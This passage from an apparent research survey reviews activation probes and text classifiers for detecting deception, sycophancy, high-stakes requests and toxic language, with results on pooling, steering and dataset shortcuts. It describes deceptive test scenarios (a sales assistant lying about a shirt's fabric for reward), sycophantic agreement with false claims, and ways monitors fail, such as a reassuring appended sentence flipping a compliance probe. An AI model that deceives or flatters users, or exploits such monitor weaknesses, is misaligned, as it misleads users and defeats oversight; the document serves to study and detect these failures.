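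The training data may have contributed to this pattern. McKenzie and colleagues removed synthetic examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial", and Bajwa and Poesio trained on the same collection. This helps guard against shortcuts, but it also makes single words less useful to a probe. A score of 0.774 is also too low for a filter that acts alone. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's best probe by AUROC caught only 5.1% of the high-stakes ones.

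For sycophancy, by contrast, reading only the last token worked better than averaging over the reply, with an AUROC of 0.879 against at most 0.825. In these examples, a professor states a belief and the assistant either agrees or gives a different answer. The replies follow a template, such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5" or "I think 18 − 12 = 6", so the difference comes in the final word or number. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap to how the data was built, since averaging mixes one informative token with the shared template. Flattery in ordinary conversation need not end on a word that reveals it, so the result doesn't show that sycophancy in general sits at the end of a reply.

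The probe may also have relied on agreement. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with the professor because the professor is right. A probe that detected agreement perfectly but had no information about who was right would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of other replies that disagree and tie with the 29% that agree, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the maths test has a similar mix, 0.879 is only slightly better. Bajwa and Poesio say that they didn't check for this shortcut. Agreement alone can't explain the best probe's score of 0.976 on new examples from the training subjects.

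### Identical answers and different answers

To detect deception, Bajwa and Poesio trained a probe on 306 true facts. Each fact appeared in two versions, one with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that described the assistant as honest, and one with a system prompt that described it as deceptive. The fact's opening words were the same in both versions, and the probe saw only the activations for those words.

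AI Liar, one of the two test sets, has a similar design. Each of its 27 scenarios pairs one question and answer with two system prompts. In one scenario, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is made of polyester. The shirt contains no cotton according to one system prompt and is cotton according to the other. Because the answer is identical under both prompts, a detector given only the answer would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The best probe reached 0.992 using only activations from the answer's tokens, so those activations must carry information from the system prompt.

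It is less clear what information they carry. In the T-shirt example, only the deceptive prompt says that the assistant badly needs a high reward and will get one by making the sale. A probe could score just as well by responding to this incentive, without comparing the answer with the facts. A stricter test would put the same incentive in both prompts and change only what the shirt is made of.

In the role-play set, the system prompt and the question stay the same and the answers differ. A student who has missed a deadline through procrastination either admits it or makes up a grandmother's operation as an excuse. Anyone who knows the scenario can point to the lie, but the best probe reached only 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that these examples are further from the training data, in which only the system prompt changed. The model's size probably matters too, as a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter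 Llama scored 0.964 on the same set. The gap between 0.992 and 0.706 therefore reflects what this probe learned more than where lies are located.

### Short passages in long texts

The strongest evidence against averaging comes from Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts. In one test, they hid harmful requests before, after or within long stretches of computer code. They also tested harmless long prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens.

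| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

A request of 50 tokens is about 1/18,000 of a prompt that long, so even a very high score for the request hardly changes the mean. Attention can fail for a similar reason. The weights aₜ must add up to 1, and hundreds of thousands of small weights on irrelevant code can together outweigh a few large ones on the request.

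MultiMax avoids this dilution but raises more false alarms. In the noise example, the highest of 100 scores was about 2.5. The highest of 900,000 would be about 4.8, so a threshold that works on short texts can be too low for long ones. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum reduces the effect of isolated spikes, and Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further tests. The last row of the table shows that pooling isn't the only cause of failure. An attention-weighted probe worked well once it was trained on long prompts, though that training cost 22 times as much.

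The evidence on invented facts also favours taking the maximum. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared pooling rules on three models and four sets of questions, and the maximum beat the mean in all twelve comparisons. Averaged over the models, the gain in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.021 on each set of questions. The maximum also did better on longer answers, by 0.01 to 0.12, although the model with the largest gap had supplied only 69 training examples with invented facts.

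Fujikawa and Sato's detector computes 256 learned features for each token, takes the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer, and combines these values into a score. The score can therefore draw on many tokens, as with MultiMax, rather than only the highest-scoring one. When they applied the maximum directly to the raw activations, it did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve comparisons. Their experiment shows that strong local signals are worth preserving, but not that each invented fact can be traced to one word.

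### When the last token wins

In two later comparisons, reading the last token worked best. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a difference-of-means probe on cases from 20 areas of regulation. Each text combined a rule with a scenario that did or did not break it. The AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum across tokens and 0.853 for the mean of all tokens. Averaging over only the response tokens gave 0.932, so much of the mean's shortfall came from including the rest of the text.

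Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews in three models. Taking the maximum across tokens did worse than using the last token in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. Taking the mean did slightly worse than the last token for truth and slightly better for sentiment, which usually runs through a whole review, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

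This is a weak test of using the highest token score, because Sadeghi and Becker found the probe's direction from activations at the last token and then used it to score every token. They point out that activations in the middle of a text may have a different average and spread, so the probe may give misleadingly high scores there. Using the highest score also never beat using the last token's score when they computed directions from averaged activations. However, they didn't train a probe on individual tokens throughout the text, which would be a fairer comparison.

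The choice of pooling rule sometimes hardly matters. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested probes for harmful responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. On complete responses, the mean scored 0.982, the last token 0.972, the rolling means 0.971 and attention 0.965. The last token did much worse when the probe had to judge a response as the model wrote it. We would expect similar scores on complete responses if the evidence has reached many of the activations by the end, so we can't tell from these scores where the evidence came from.

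### What a high score at one token means

The model computes hₜ from the prompt and every token up to and including the t-th, so a high score at one token doesn't mean the fault is in that word. In AI Liar, the clearest case, the two answers have the same words, and the difference in their scores comes entirely from the system prompt.

Sadhu and colleagues showed the problem by appending one sentence to their cases, written in the style of a company following the rules. The probe then changed its verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while a classifier based on word counts changed its verdict on only 3.4%. Putting a sentence with the opposite verdict at the beginning had almost no effect on the probe. The violation was still in the text when the sentence came at the end, but the last token now mainly reflected that sentence's reassuring style. The last token's AUROC of 0.952 therefore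 depended on the text ending with the description of the case. When they moved the rule to the end instead, the AUROC fell to 0.668.

The probe also failed to detect the intended relation between a scenario and the rule it was paired with. For example, keeping personal data for 400 days breaks a rule that requires deletion within 90 days, but not a rule that allows longer storage. Yet deleting the rule from the text, or replacing it with one from a different area, did not significantly lower the probe's accuracy in any of the 20 areas. The probe had apparently learned what descriptions of violations tend to sound like. This was enough for a high AUROC because the labels in this dataset were nearly predictable from the scenarios alone.

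Signals that appear before any objectionable word need the same caution. To detect an intention to deceive before any false word appeared, Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words from their training facts, so that each sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. But a probe might instead detect the instruction to be deceptive, which the model had received whether or not it would follow it.

An intervention may work best in a different place from a probe. Bajwa and Poesio added the probes' directions back into the activations, a technique called steering. Detection worked best at layer 20 of the model's 32 for high-stakes situations and at layer 19 for sycophancy, but steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10. They measured that effect by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. In most tests, steering changed the model's answer to this question but had little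 effect on the replies it wrote. In the main exception, sycophancy in the replies rose sharply, but their coherence collapsed. In all six combinations of model and concept that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the direction that detected the concept best was different from the one that steered it best.

Nothing after a token can affect its activations, so the cause of its score cannot come later in the text. To find the source among the earlier tokens or in the prompt, researchers have to change the text and run the probe again. McKenzie and colleagues did this with a question from someone who had carried a food delivery out through "emergency exit doors" and wondered if that was wrong. Their probe classified the question as high-stakes, but when they deleted "emergency", it classified it as low-stakes. The probe had misclassified the original question because of that word.

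## Toxic language

Researchers tend to call a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave a conversation. Toxicity looks like the clearest example of a word-level fault, because a reader can usually point to the slur or insult. A list of 119 words finds most of the text that annotators mark as toxic, but the studies behind this finding used online comments that researchers had selected for being toxic. The same words also appear in harmless text, and stereotypes and veiled insults often contain none of them.

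### What annotators mark

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) built a dataset for *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, a competition on finding toxic words. They started with about 30,000 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of online discussions. At least three raters had judged each comment, and a majority had called it toxic. Between two and seven new annotators per comment then highlighted the words that made it toxic. Annotators ticked a box instead if they thought the comment wasn't toxic or that all of it should be highlighted. A character counted as toxic if a majority had highlighted it. The finished dataset had 10,629 comments.

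Most of the marked spans in the training data were single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occurred hundreds of times. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 2.29 words per span and 35 words per comment. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the marked text made up 13.2% of the average comment. This is a larger share than 2.29 words out of 35, partly because one word can be a third of a short comment such as "Youre an idiot." Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa over characters, was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 in later checks.

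No span was marked in 6.1% of the training comments and 19.7% of the test comments. Schouten and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have disagreed about which words were toxic, or agreed that the toxicity was implicit. "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no marked span even though its insulting words are obvious, so disagreement is the more likely explanation there. The difference between the two sets also suggests that the annotation process played a part, because both came from the same pool of comments and there is no obvious reason why implicit toxicity should be three times as common in one of them.

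A fuller release of the data had many more comments without a span. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), three people annotated each of about 11,000 comments, and about 5,000 comments ended up with no agreed span. One of these comments complains about "all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture", which is hostile as a whole but contains no insulting word.

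In a separate check, five annotators read 87 of the comments, and a majority found only 51 of them toxic. The other 36 (41%) could not have a majority span, because most annotators saw nothing toxic to mark. If that share held for the whole release, it would account for most of the comments without a span. The sample is small, though, and the two explanations overlap, since some readers don't recognise a veiled insult as an insult. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.65 for the 31 comments that all five called toxic and 0.48 for all 87.

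### A list of 119 words

The team that won the competition also tested a very simple method. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, gave each word w a score:

toxicity(w) = (occurrences of w inside marked spans) / (all occurrences of w in the training comments).

A word that appeared 100 times, 80 of them inside a marked span, would score 0.8. They kept the 119 words that scored above 0.5 and marked every occurrence of them in the test comments. The table compares this list with their winning system, which combined three neural networks, and with two ready-made lists of abusive words. Precision is the share of the text a method marked that the annotators considered toxic, and recall is the share of the toxic text that the method found. All figures are averages over comments, on a scale of 0 to 100.

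| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 75.0 | 89.7 | 70.8 |
| 119 words from the training data | 76.7 | 82.2 | 65.0 |
| Ready-made list, 2,989 words | 66.2 | 72.0 | 51.0 |
| Ready-made list, 551 words | 75.1 | 44.5 | 33.1 |

The neural networks, which take context into account, scored less than 6 points above a word list that ignores it. Marking characters at random scored 12.2. So the view that toxicity sits in particular words works well for these comments.

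Marking toxic words works less well for comments without a toxic span. A system scored 100 on such a comment if it marked nothing and 0 if it marked anything, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that many teams did extremely poorly on them. If the winning system had scored 0 on all these comments, it would have averaged 88 on the rest, and two-thirds of its lost points would have come from the comments without a span. Longer spans were also difficult. Salemi and colleagues trained a classifier on labels for whole comments and used its attention weights to find the toxic words. This method found 78% of the single-word spans but only 16% of the longer ones in full.

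The word score's denominator counts occurrences in toxic comments only, so a word can score highly even if people mostly use it harmlessly. The competition couldn't reveal this weakness. Schouten and colleagues ran several span detectors on non-toxic comments from the same archive, where the correct result is to mark nothing. A neural network trained on the competition data marked something in 49% of them. A ready-made word list did so in 78%, although some of its matches were only parts of words, such as "ho" and "lame" in "somehow blame". Using a classifier to judge first whether each comment as a whole was toxic prevented most of these false alarms, reducing the figures to about 5% for both methods.

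### Moving to another platform

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on one platform worked on another. Their other dataset, HateXplain, consists of posts from Twitter and Gab. They compared word lists, a fine-tuned language model (BERT) and rationale extraction, which applies attribution to a whole-comment classifier and marks the words with the largest shares. These are the F1 scores on toxic texts for the best version of each method:

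| Method | Civil Comments, same training source | Civil Comments, other source | HateXplain, same training source | HateXplain, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made word list | 46.1 | 46.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 64.4 | 27.5 | 74.9 | 42.8 |
| Rationale extraction | 57.6 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 |
| Word list from training data | 59.8 | 13.6 | 64.7 | 24.6 |

The ready-made lists did best across platforms mainly because they did not depend on a training source, but a score of 46 or 47 is still poor. The lists learned from training data lost the most, which suggests that much of their earlier success came from containing one community's favourite insults. BERT also lost more than a third of its score in each direction.

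Rationale extraction often missed even explicit words. Such misses occurred in about 37% of the errors that Schouten and colleagues sampled for this method, compared with 21% and 32% for BERT and 20% and 2% for the ready-made lists. One likely reason is that a classifier may need only one insult to label a text as toxic, so the method attributes little importance to the others. Salemi and colleagues saw this in their attention weights, which concentrated on a single word. Schouten and colleagues also doubted the human labels in 24% of the sampled errors on Civil Comments and 41% of those on HateXplain.

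### Rewriting toxic comments

If the marked words make a comment toxic, changing them should make it civil. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 2,778 toxic comments that crowdworkers had rewritten to be civil. A detector trained on the researchers' span data found toxic words in 1,354 of the originals. In all but six of these, the crowdworkers had changed every toxic span. In one exception, "he's not that stupid" became "he's not stupid", which is kinder but keeps the marked word.

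This is good evidence that people treat the marked words as part of the problem. It doesn't show that changing those words alone would have been enough, since the crowdworkers could change anything. The detector found no toxic words in the other 1,424 originals, slightly more than half, but a separate classifier gave them an average toxicity score of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for the comments with toxic words.

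Two rewriting models made different kinds of error. One, trained on pairs of toxic and civil comments, changed all the marked words in 62.0% of the comments that had any, but the classifier still judged about one in eight of those rewrites toxic. The other, trained without such pairs, changed all the marked words in 96.9% of comments, and few of its rewrites were still toxic. However, it often invented new content, and could remove an insult by discarding the message that contained it. Its rewrites scored 34.5% for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 82.1% for the first model's.

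*LASER-EDIT* (Son, Eom and colleagues, 2026) studied how to repair toxic text written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. It used a small toxicity scorer to find the tokens that most influenced the scorer's output. This method found about 75% of the words responsible for toxicity in a test set. A language model then rewrote only the parts the scorer had located. All 332 edited texts passed an external toxicity check, but asking the model to revise the whole text could also achieve a 100% pass rate. Average toxicity was slightly lower with the scorer's locations (0.109) than when the language model had to find the toxic parts itself (0.137).

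Knowing where the faults were helped more when a text had two of them. Son and colleagues took 561 sentences that were toxic and also contradicted a given statement. Revising the whole sentence fixed both faults in 66.7% of cases, and almost all the failures were sentences that had become civil but still contradicted the statement. This fits the idea that toxicity is often in the words, while contradiction depends on how the sentence relates to the statement. Giving the editor locations from the small scorers raised the success rate to 70.0%. Locations from a language model raised it to 80.0% when the model looked for each fault separately, but lowered it to 61.7% when it looked for both at once. The highest rate, 86.8%, came from a method that also used the scorers to choose the replacement words, so location alone can't explain it.

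### Toxicity without toxic words

ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, is a common test of implicit hate. Its statements avoid slurs and swearing. One is the claim that a person's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin. This is plainly racist, although none of its words is offensive on its own.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. They compared ToxiGen with explicit hate from Civil Comments:

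| Service | Explicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed | AUROC, explicit | AUROC, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 51.9% | 0.974 | 0.792 |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 35.5% | 0.674 | 0.650 |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.1% | 63.9% | 0.817 | 0.670 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 33.2% | 0.869 | 0.872 |
| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 20.9% | 75.4% | 0.972 | 0.829 |

Every service missed a larger share of implicit hate than of explicit hate. Google's service missed the smallest share of explicit hate, but it also flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments. Perspective missed three-quarters of the implicit hate, yet it ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one 83% of the time (an AUROC of 0.83). OpenAI's service ranked implicit hate above harmless statements as reliably as it did explicit hate. These classifiers do pick up some implicit hate, but they score much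 of it below a threshold that suits open insults. A lower threshold would catch more of it but also flag more harmless comments.

ToxiGen may exaggerate the problem, because its creators designed it to be difficult. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, notes that several toxicity classifiers performed poorly on text generated with ToxiGen's method. On SBIC, a collection of real posts that focuses on implicit hate and stereotypes, the five services missed between 22% and 55%. The survey also describes a small classifier that matched or beat large language models at recognising harmful content after training on LifeTox, another dataset of implicit toxicity. Classifiers can therefore learn to recognise implicit toxicity, even if a word list can't capture it.

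Harmless text can contain suspicious words for several reasons:

- **Names of groups.** Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words such as "black". Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.
- **Quotation and counter-speech.** People who argue against hate speech often repeat it, and all five services tended to flag them. In the 2022 study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the best span detector marked toxic words in a comment that questioned whether "people are dumb" was the best description. The annotators had agreed on no toxic span there, but they did mark "idiots" in a comment that only speculated about someone else's opinion.
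- **Reclaimed slurs and dialect.** Members of a group may use a slur among themselves as a sign of solidarity. The services tended to flag this too. Hartmann and colleagues also cite earlier research in which features of African-American English correlated more strongly with hate-speech labels than features of white-aligned English did.

Other remarks are toxic only as replies. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) includes a comment that begins "So is his mother", which could be a compliment or an insult depending on what someone had just called the son. The same can be true of a chatbot's answers. "Most of them, yes" is harmless if the user asked whether the local shops open on Sundays, but bigoted if the user asked whether immigrants are criminals.

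### Implicit toxicity in model outputs

Civil Comments is a poor guide to the toxicity of current chat assistants because people arguing online wrote its comments, whereas developers train assistants to be polite. Selecting comments that most raters called toxic probably also favoured open insults. If training removes rude words more easily than stereotypes, the toxicity left in a model's output will be harder to locate than the toxicity in the competition data.

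*IF-GUIDE* (2025) offers some evidence that implicit toxicity does not depend only on particular words. The paper measured implicit toxicity in the output of Pythia-1B, a small open model, with a classifier trained to detect it. Filtering by words reduced the probability of toxic output from 0.563 to 0.455. The paper's own method, which estimates how training text influences the model, reduced it to 0.230. Some of the modest reduction from word filtering may have been in explicit toxicity, which the classifier might also detect.

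A judge that is weak on implicit hate can make detoxification look more complete than it is. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tests DExperts on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At each token, DExperts raises the probability of words that are likely under a model trained on civil text and lowers the probability of words that are likely under one trained on toxic text. Perspective rated about 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations of harmless prompts as toxic without DExperts, and none with it. With DExperts, 98.5% of the continuations of ToxiGen prompts also passed.

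The remaining 1.5% is a poor measure of how much implicit hate got through. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. A similar rate of false alarms on GPT-2's text could account for most of the 1.5%, and Perspective could have missed many hateful continuations.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that toxic prompts tended to produce toxic outputs and harmless prompts mostly produced harmless ones. The study also used Perspective to score outputs, so a brief reply agreeing with a bigoted question could easily have been scored as harmless.

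### Rude wording and dangerous information

Whether a response is rude is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. "Unplug the damn toaster before you stick a fork in it" is good advice with a swear word. A courteous recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous but contains nothing that would make a reader leave the conversation, so the annotators of Civil Comments would have had no reason to mark it as toxic under their definition. A list of violent words can also block harmless text, such as a medical answer about "killing cancer cells", an example from Surana and colleagues.

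Toxic language and dangerous information also need different repairs. Deleting "damn" fixes the advice about the toaster without changing its meaning. Changing the recipe's tone would not make it safe, because the danger lies in its ingredients, quantities and steps, many of which would be harmless in another text. A filter for dangerous information therefore needs labels for what a passage enables a reader to do. A high score on detecting toxic spans is no evidence that the filter can recognise dangerous passages.

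## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or side with the user rather than be accurate or judge independently. Sycophantic replies are usually polite, so a list of objectionable words does little to help find them. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for sycophancy. The user must have expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply must move towards it, and the move must make the reply less truthful, less critical or less complete. Warmth and agreement alone don't count as sycophancy. A reader who sees only the reply can't check any of the three conditions.

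A reply can meet this definition without saying anything false. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user says that an advisor is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths but suggests checking it again before submission. Another says the advisor is probably too cautious and the introduction needs little more work. Only the second is sycophantic, because it leaves out a caveat the user needed.

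Sycophancy takes four main forms, which correspond closely to the four mechanisms that Li and colleagues distinguish:

| Form | Example | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | "Yes, you are right" to a user who thinks that 18 − 12 = 5 | Relational |
| Endorsing a judgement without examining it | Telling the user that the advisor is too cautious | Relational, and an omission of the missing scrutiny |
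| Flattery | "You are brilliant" before the answer to a simple sum | Span-level, or spread if the praise comes in small doses |
| Giving way under pressure | Changing a recommendation after "Are you sure?" | Relational, because it depends on earlier turns |

Flattery is the easiest form of sycophancy to highlight in a response, but whether a phrase is flattery can depend on the work it praises. For example, "This is an excellent proof" is flattery only if the proof is poor.

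### When the same agreement is right or wrong

Suppose one user says 18 − 12 = 6, another says it is 5, and the model answers both with "Yes, you are right". An annotator could highlight those four words as the model's stance in either conversation, but they are a fault only in the second. As with any relational fault, a detector that reads only the reply would have an AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs. Changing "yes" to "no" in both replies would correct the second but make the first wrong. Training that penalises agreement phrases wherever they occur has the same problem.

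A judge who can subtract can tell from the user's message that the second reply is wrong, but not that it is sycophantic. A model that couldn't subtract might agree with the user out of ignorance, so a sycophantic model and a non-sycophantic one could produce the same conversation word for word.

Researchers can test whether a model knows the answer to a question by asking it without the user's opinion. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* and kept only questions for which the model knew the answer under a neutral prompt.

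### Two kinds of agreement inside the model

Vennemeyer and colleagues then looked for differences in the model's activations between sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used sums and eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They varied whether the user's claim was correct and, separately, whether the reply praised the user. They also varied the wording of the praise so that a detector couldn't rely on a few words. "Terribly effective" counted as praise, but "perfectly adequate" did not.

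The direction for each behaviour was a difference of means, calculated from activations at the end of the sentence. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model, the early layers mostly separated agreement from disagreement. In those layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and between layers 20 and 30 the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both.

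Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to the model's activations changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers. Neither of the other two behaviours changed by more than 1.0 point. Adding the praise direction also had little effect on agreement in this model. A developer who trained a model to stop giving compliments could therefore still have a model that agreed with false claims.

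The evidence that praise is separate is fairly strong, but the results for agreement don't require two distinct kinds of agreement. Suppose the model has one signal, **a**, for agreeing with the user and another, **t**, at right angles to it, for giving a true answer. The direction for sycophantic agreement would then be roughly **a** − **t**, and the direction for genuine agreement **a** + **t**. Their cosine similarity would be

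(|**a**|² − |**t**|²) / (|**a**|² + |**t**|²).

This is close to 1 when the truth signal is weak, as it might be in early layers, and 0 when the two signals are equally strong. Steering along **a** − **t** would encourage agreement with false claims. With true claims, its two parts would have opposite effects and might leave the rate of agreement unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. On either account, the activations contain information about whether the claim is true even while the model agrees with it.

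The replies in these tests restate the claim, as in "I think 18 − 12 = 5", and so do the templates used to get the last-token probe results on sycophancy. A stricter test would make the entire reply "Yes, you are right", so that the wording is identical in both cases.

The separation was weaker on harder questions about common misconceptions, for which Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't check what the model knew. Before steering, 49.8% of the model's outputs agreed with misinformation from the user. Steering towards sycophantic agreement was still selective, changing that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected one. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9.

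### Extracting the model's stance

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tried to mark the part of a response where sycophancy appears. They started with 3,480 prompts, each paired with a truthful response and a sycophantic one. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct each response with its prompt, but without the other response, and had it copy the continuous passage that most directly expressed a stance on the user's claim. A program accepted a passage only if it found that passage in the response. After up to three retries, 6,678 of the 6,960 responses (95.9%) had an accepted passage.

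Sycophantic passages can make up much of a short answer. Wang and colleagues gave the extracting model two worked examples, in which the sycophantic passage took up 13 of 21 words and 12 of 19. The first passage includes a compliment on the user's "brilliant" point and agreement that the sun goes round the earth, and leaves out only a remark about the history of the idea. One passage can therefore contain both flattery and false agreement, which Vennemeyer and colleagues found to be separate inside the model.

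The high success rate shows that most responses have a passage that states their position, but not that the fault is confined to that passage. The method found such a passage in 3,334 sycophantic responses and 3,344 truthful ones, so its presence does not distinguish the two.

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from 23 models. The positive examples were the stance passages of sycophantic responses. The negative examples were the stance passages of truthful responses, the prompt, and all text outside the stance in both kinds of response. This labelling is accurate only if the fault lies entirely in the stance passage. If a sycophantic response also left out a warning or used a flattering tone elsewhere, the classifier was still trained to classify the rest of it as harmless.

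In the few examples that Wang and colleagues plotted token by token, the model's activations sometimes moved towards or through the region typical of sycophancy before the marked passage began, while the model was still writing the opening of its reply. This may mean that the model begins to organise an agreeable response before it writes a recognisably sycophantic phrase. But activations also reflect the prompt, so the early movement might instead reflect the user's false claim.

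The geometry results concern where sycophancy lies in the network, not in the text. The classifiers selected between 42 and 101 internal units per model, with a median of 62. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 such units in total. Classifiers for different models gave similar scores to the same responses, with an average correlation of 0.95, but they were all trained on the same labels.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from sycophancy, using both supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to prefer one response in a pair over the other. They compared the small set of directions associated with sycophancy before and after training, using an overlap score where 1 means no change. The overlap was 0.77 and 0.80 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.94 in both cases after DPO. They conclude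 that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behaviour, while preference training mostly changes how the model uses that structure.

However, DPO had less opportunity than fine-tuning to change the model. Its learning rate was 20 times lower, and it ran for 60 steps, compared with 120 or 360 for fine-tuning. On the study's two behaviour scores, the models trained towards and away from sycophancy differed by 0.44 and 0.32 after fine-tuning, but by only 0.03 and 0.04 after DPO. DPO may have left the internal structure unchanged because it hardly changed the behaviour.

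### The trigger in the prompt

Attribution can also show which part of a prompt led a model to agree. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five models with about 8 billion parameters each. Every prompt included the credentials of one or two fictitious experts and a claim that a wrong option was correct. They used every combination of 285 questions, three wrong options per question, six prompt arrangements and five models, for a total of 25,650 items.

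Nguyen and colleagues used integrated gradients to give each prompt token a share, A(t), of the model's score for the letter it chose. They then calculated an Authority Share Index:

ASI = P(authority) / [P(authority) + P(question)],

where P is the sum of max(0, A(t)) over the tokens in that part of the prompt. An index of 0.5 means that the text about the authority and the text of the question contributed equally. Tokens that counted against the chosen answer are left out.

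The index was higher for sycophantic answers than for correct ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt arrangement, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. In four of the five models, the claim also made up a larger part of the authority's share when the model gave in than when it resisted. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the claim mattered more than the credentials. Moving the claim later in the prompt raised the rate of sycophancy by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points.

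Some of the difference in the index may come from the design. If the expert says "A" and the model answers "A", that letter appears in both the claim and the list of options, whereas a correct answer of "B" appears only in the options. Removing the claim or the credentials and running the model again would test more directly which one changed the answer.

This study finds the trigger for sycophancy in the prompt, but it can't show where in a response sycophancy sits, because every answer was a single letter. Nguyen and colleagues also counted every wrong answer that matched the expert's as sycophantic, even though the model might have got some of those questions wrong anyway.

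They then used the attributions to build a steering vector. They masked the five most influential tokens in prompts that had produced sycophantic answers, and averaged the resulting differences in activations. Steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 combinations, in the best case from 96.1% to 25.1%. But a model that picked one of four letters at random would match the expert 25% of the time. The best results for four of the five models were between 24.3% and 25.3%, so steering may have made their answers random. Only a rise in correct answers would show that the models had become better at resisting the expert.

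### Advice that lacks criticism

People who ask for advice often make no factual claim that a model could wrongly accept. Cheng, Yu and colleagues developed *ELEPHANT* (2025) to measure social sycophancy in such cases. They define it as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to maintain with others. The framework compares models with people on five behaviours, including emotional validation, moral endorsement and acceptance of the user's framing.

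One of its datasets comes from AITA, an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's consensus was that the poster was in the wrong, the eight models tested still approved of the poster's behaviour in 42% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measures moral endorsement by instructing an AI judge to decide whether a response suggests that the person did something wrong. If the judge answers no, it has found no criticism anywhere in the response, so the fault is an omission and there is no sentence to mark. Suppose a user has shouted at a sister for arriving late, and the model replies, "It makes sense that you were hurt." That sentence is fine in a reply that goes on to suggest an apology. A reply that offers only sympathy can keep that sentence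 but needs the suggestion added.

Tone and framing can also be evidence of sycophancy, spread over the whole reply. A model may repeatedly describe events from the user's side or soften every doubt without writing a single sentence that an annotator would object to. However, Li and colleagues point out that protecting someone's face isn't a fault in itself. A model that is gentler than people on a forum may just be more polite. The AITA results are stronger evidence than a difference in tone because they compare the model's verdict with a human one, although the forum's consensus can also be wrong.

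### Changes between turns

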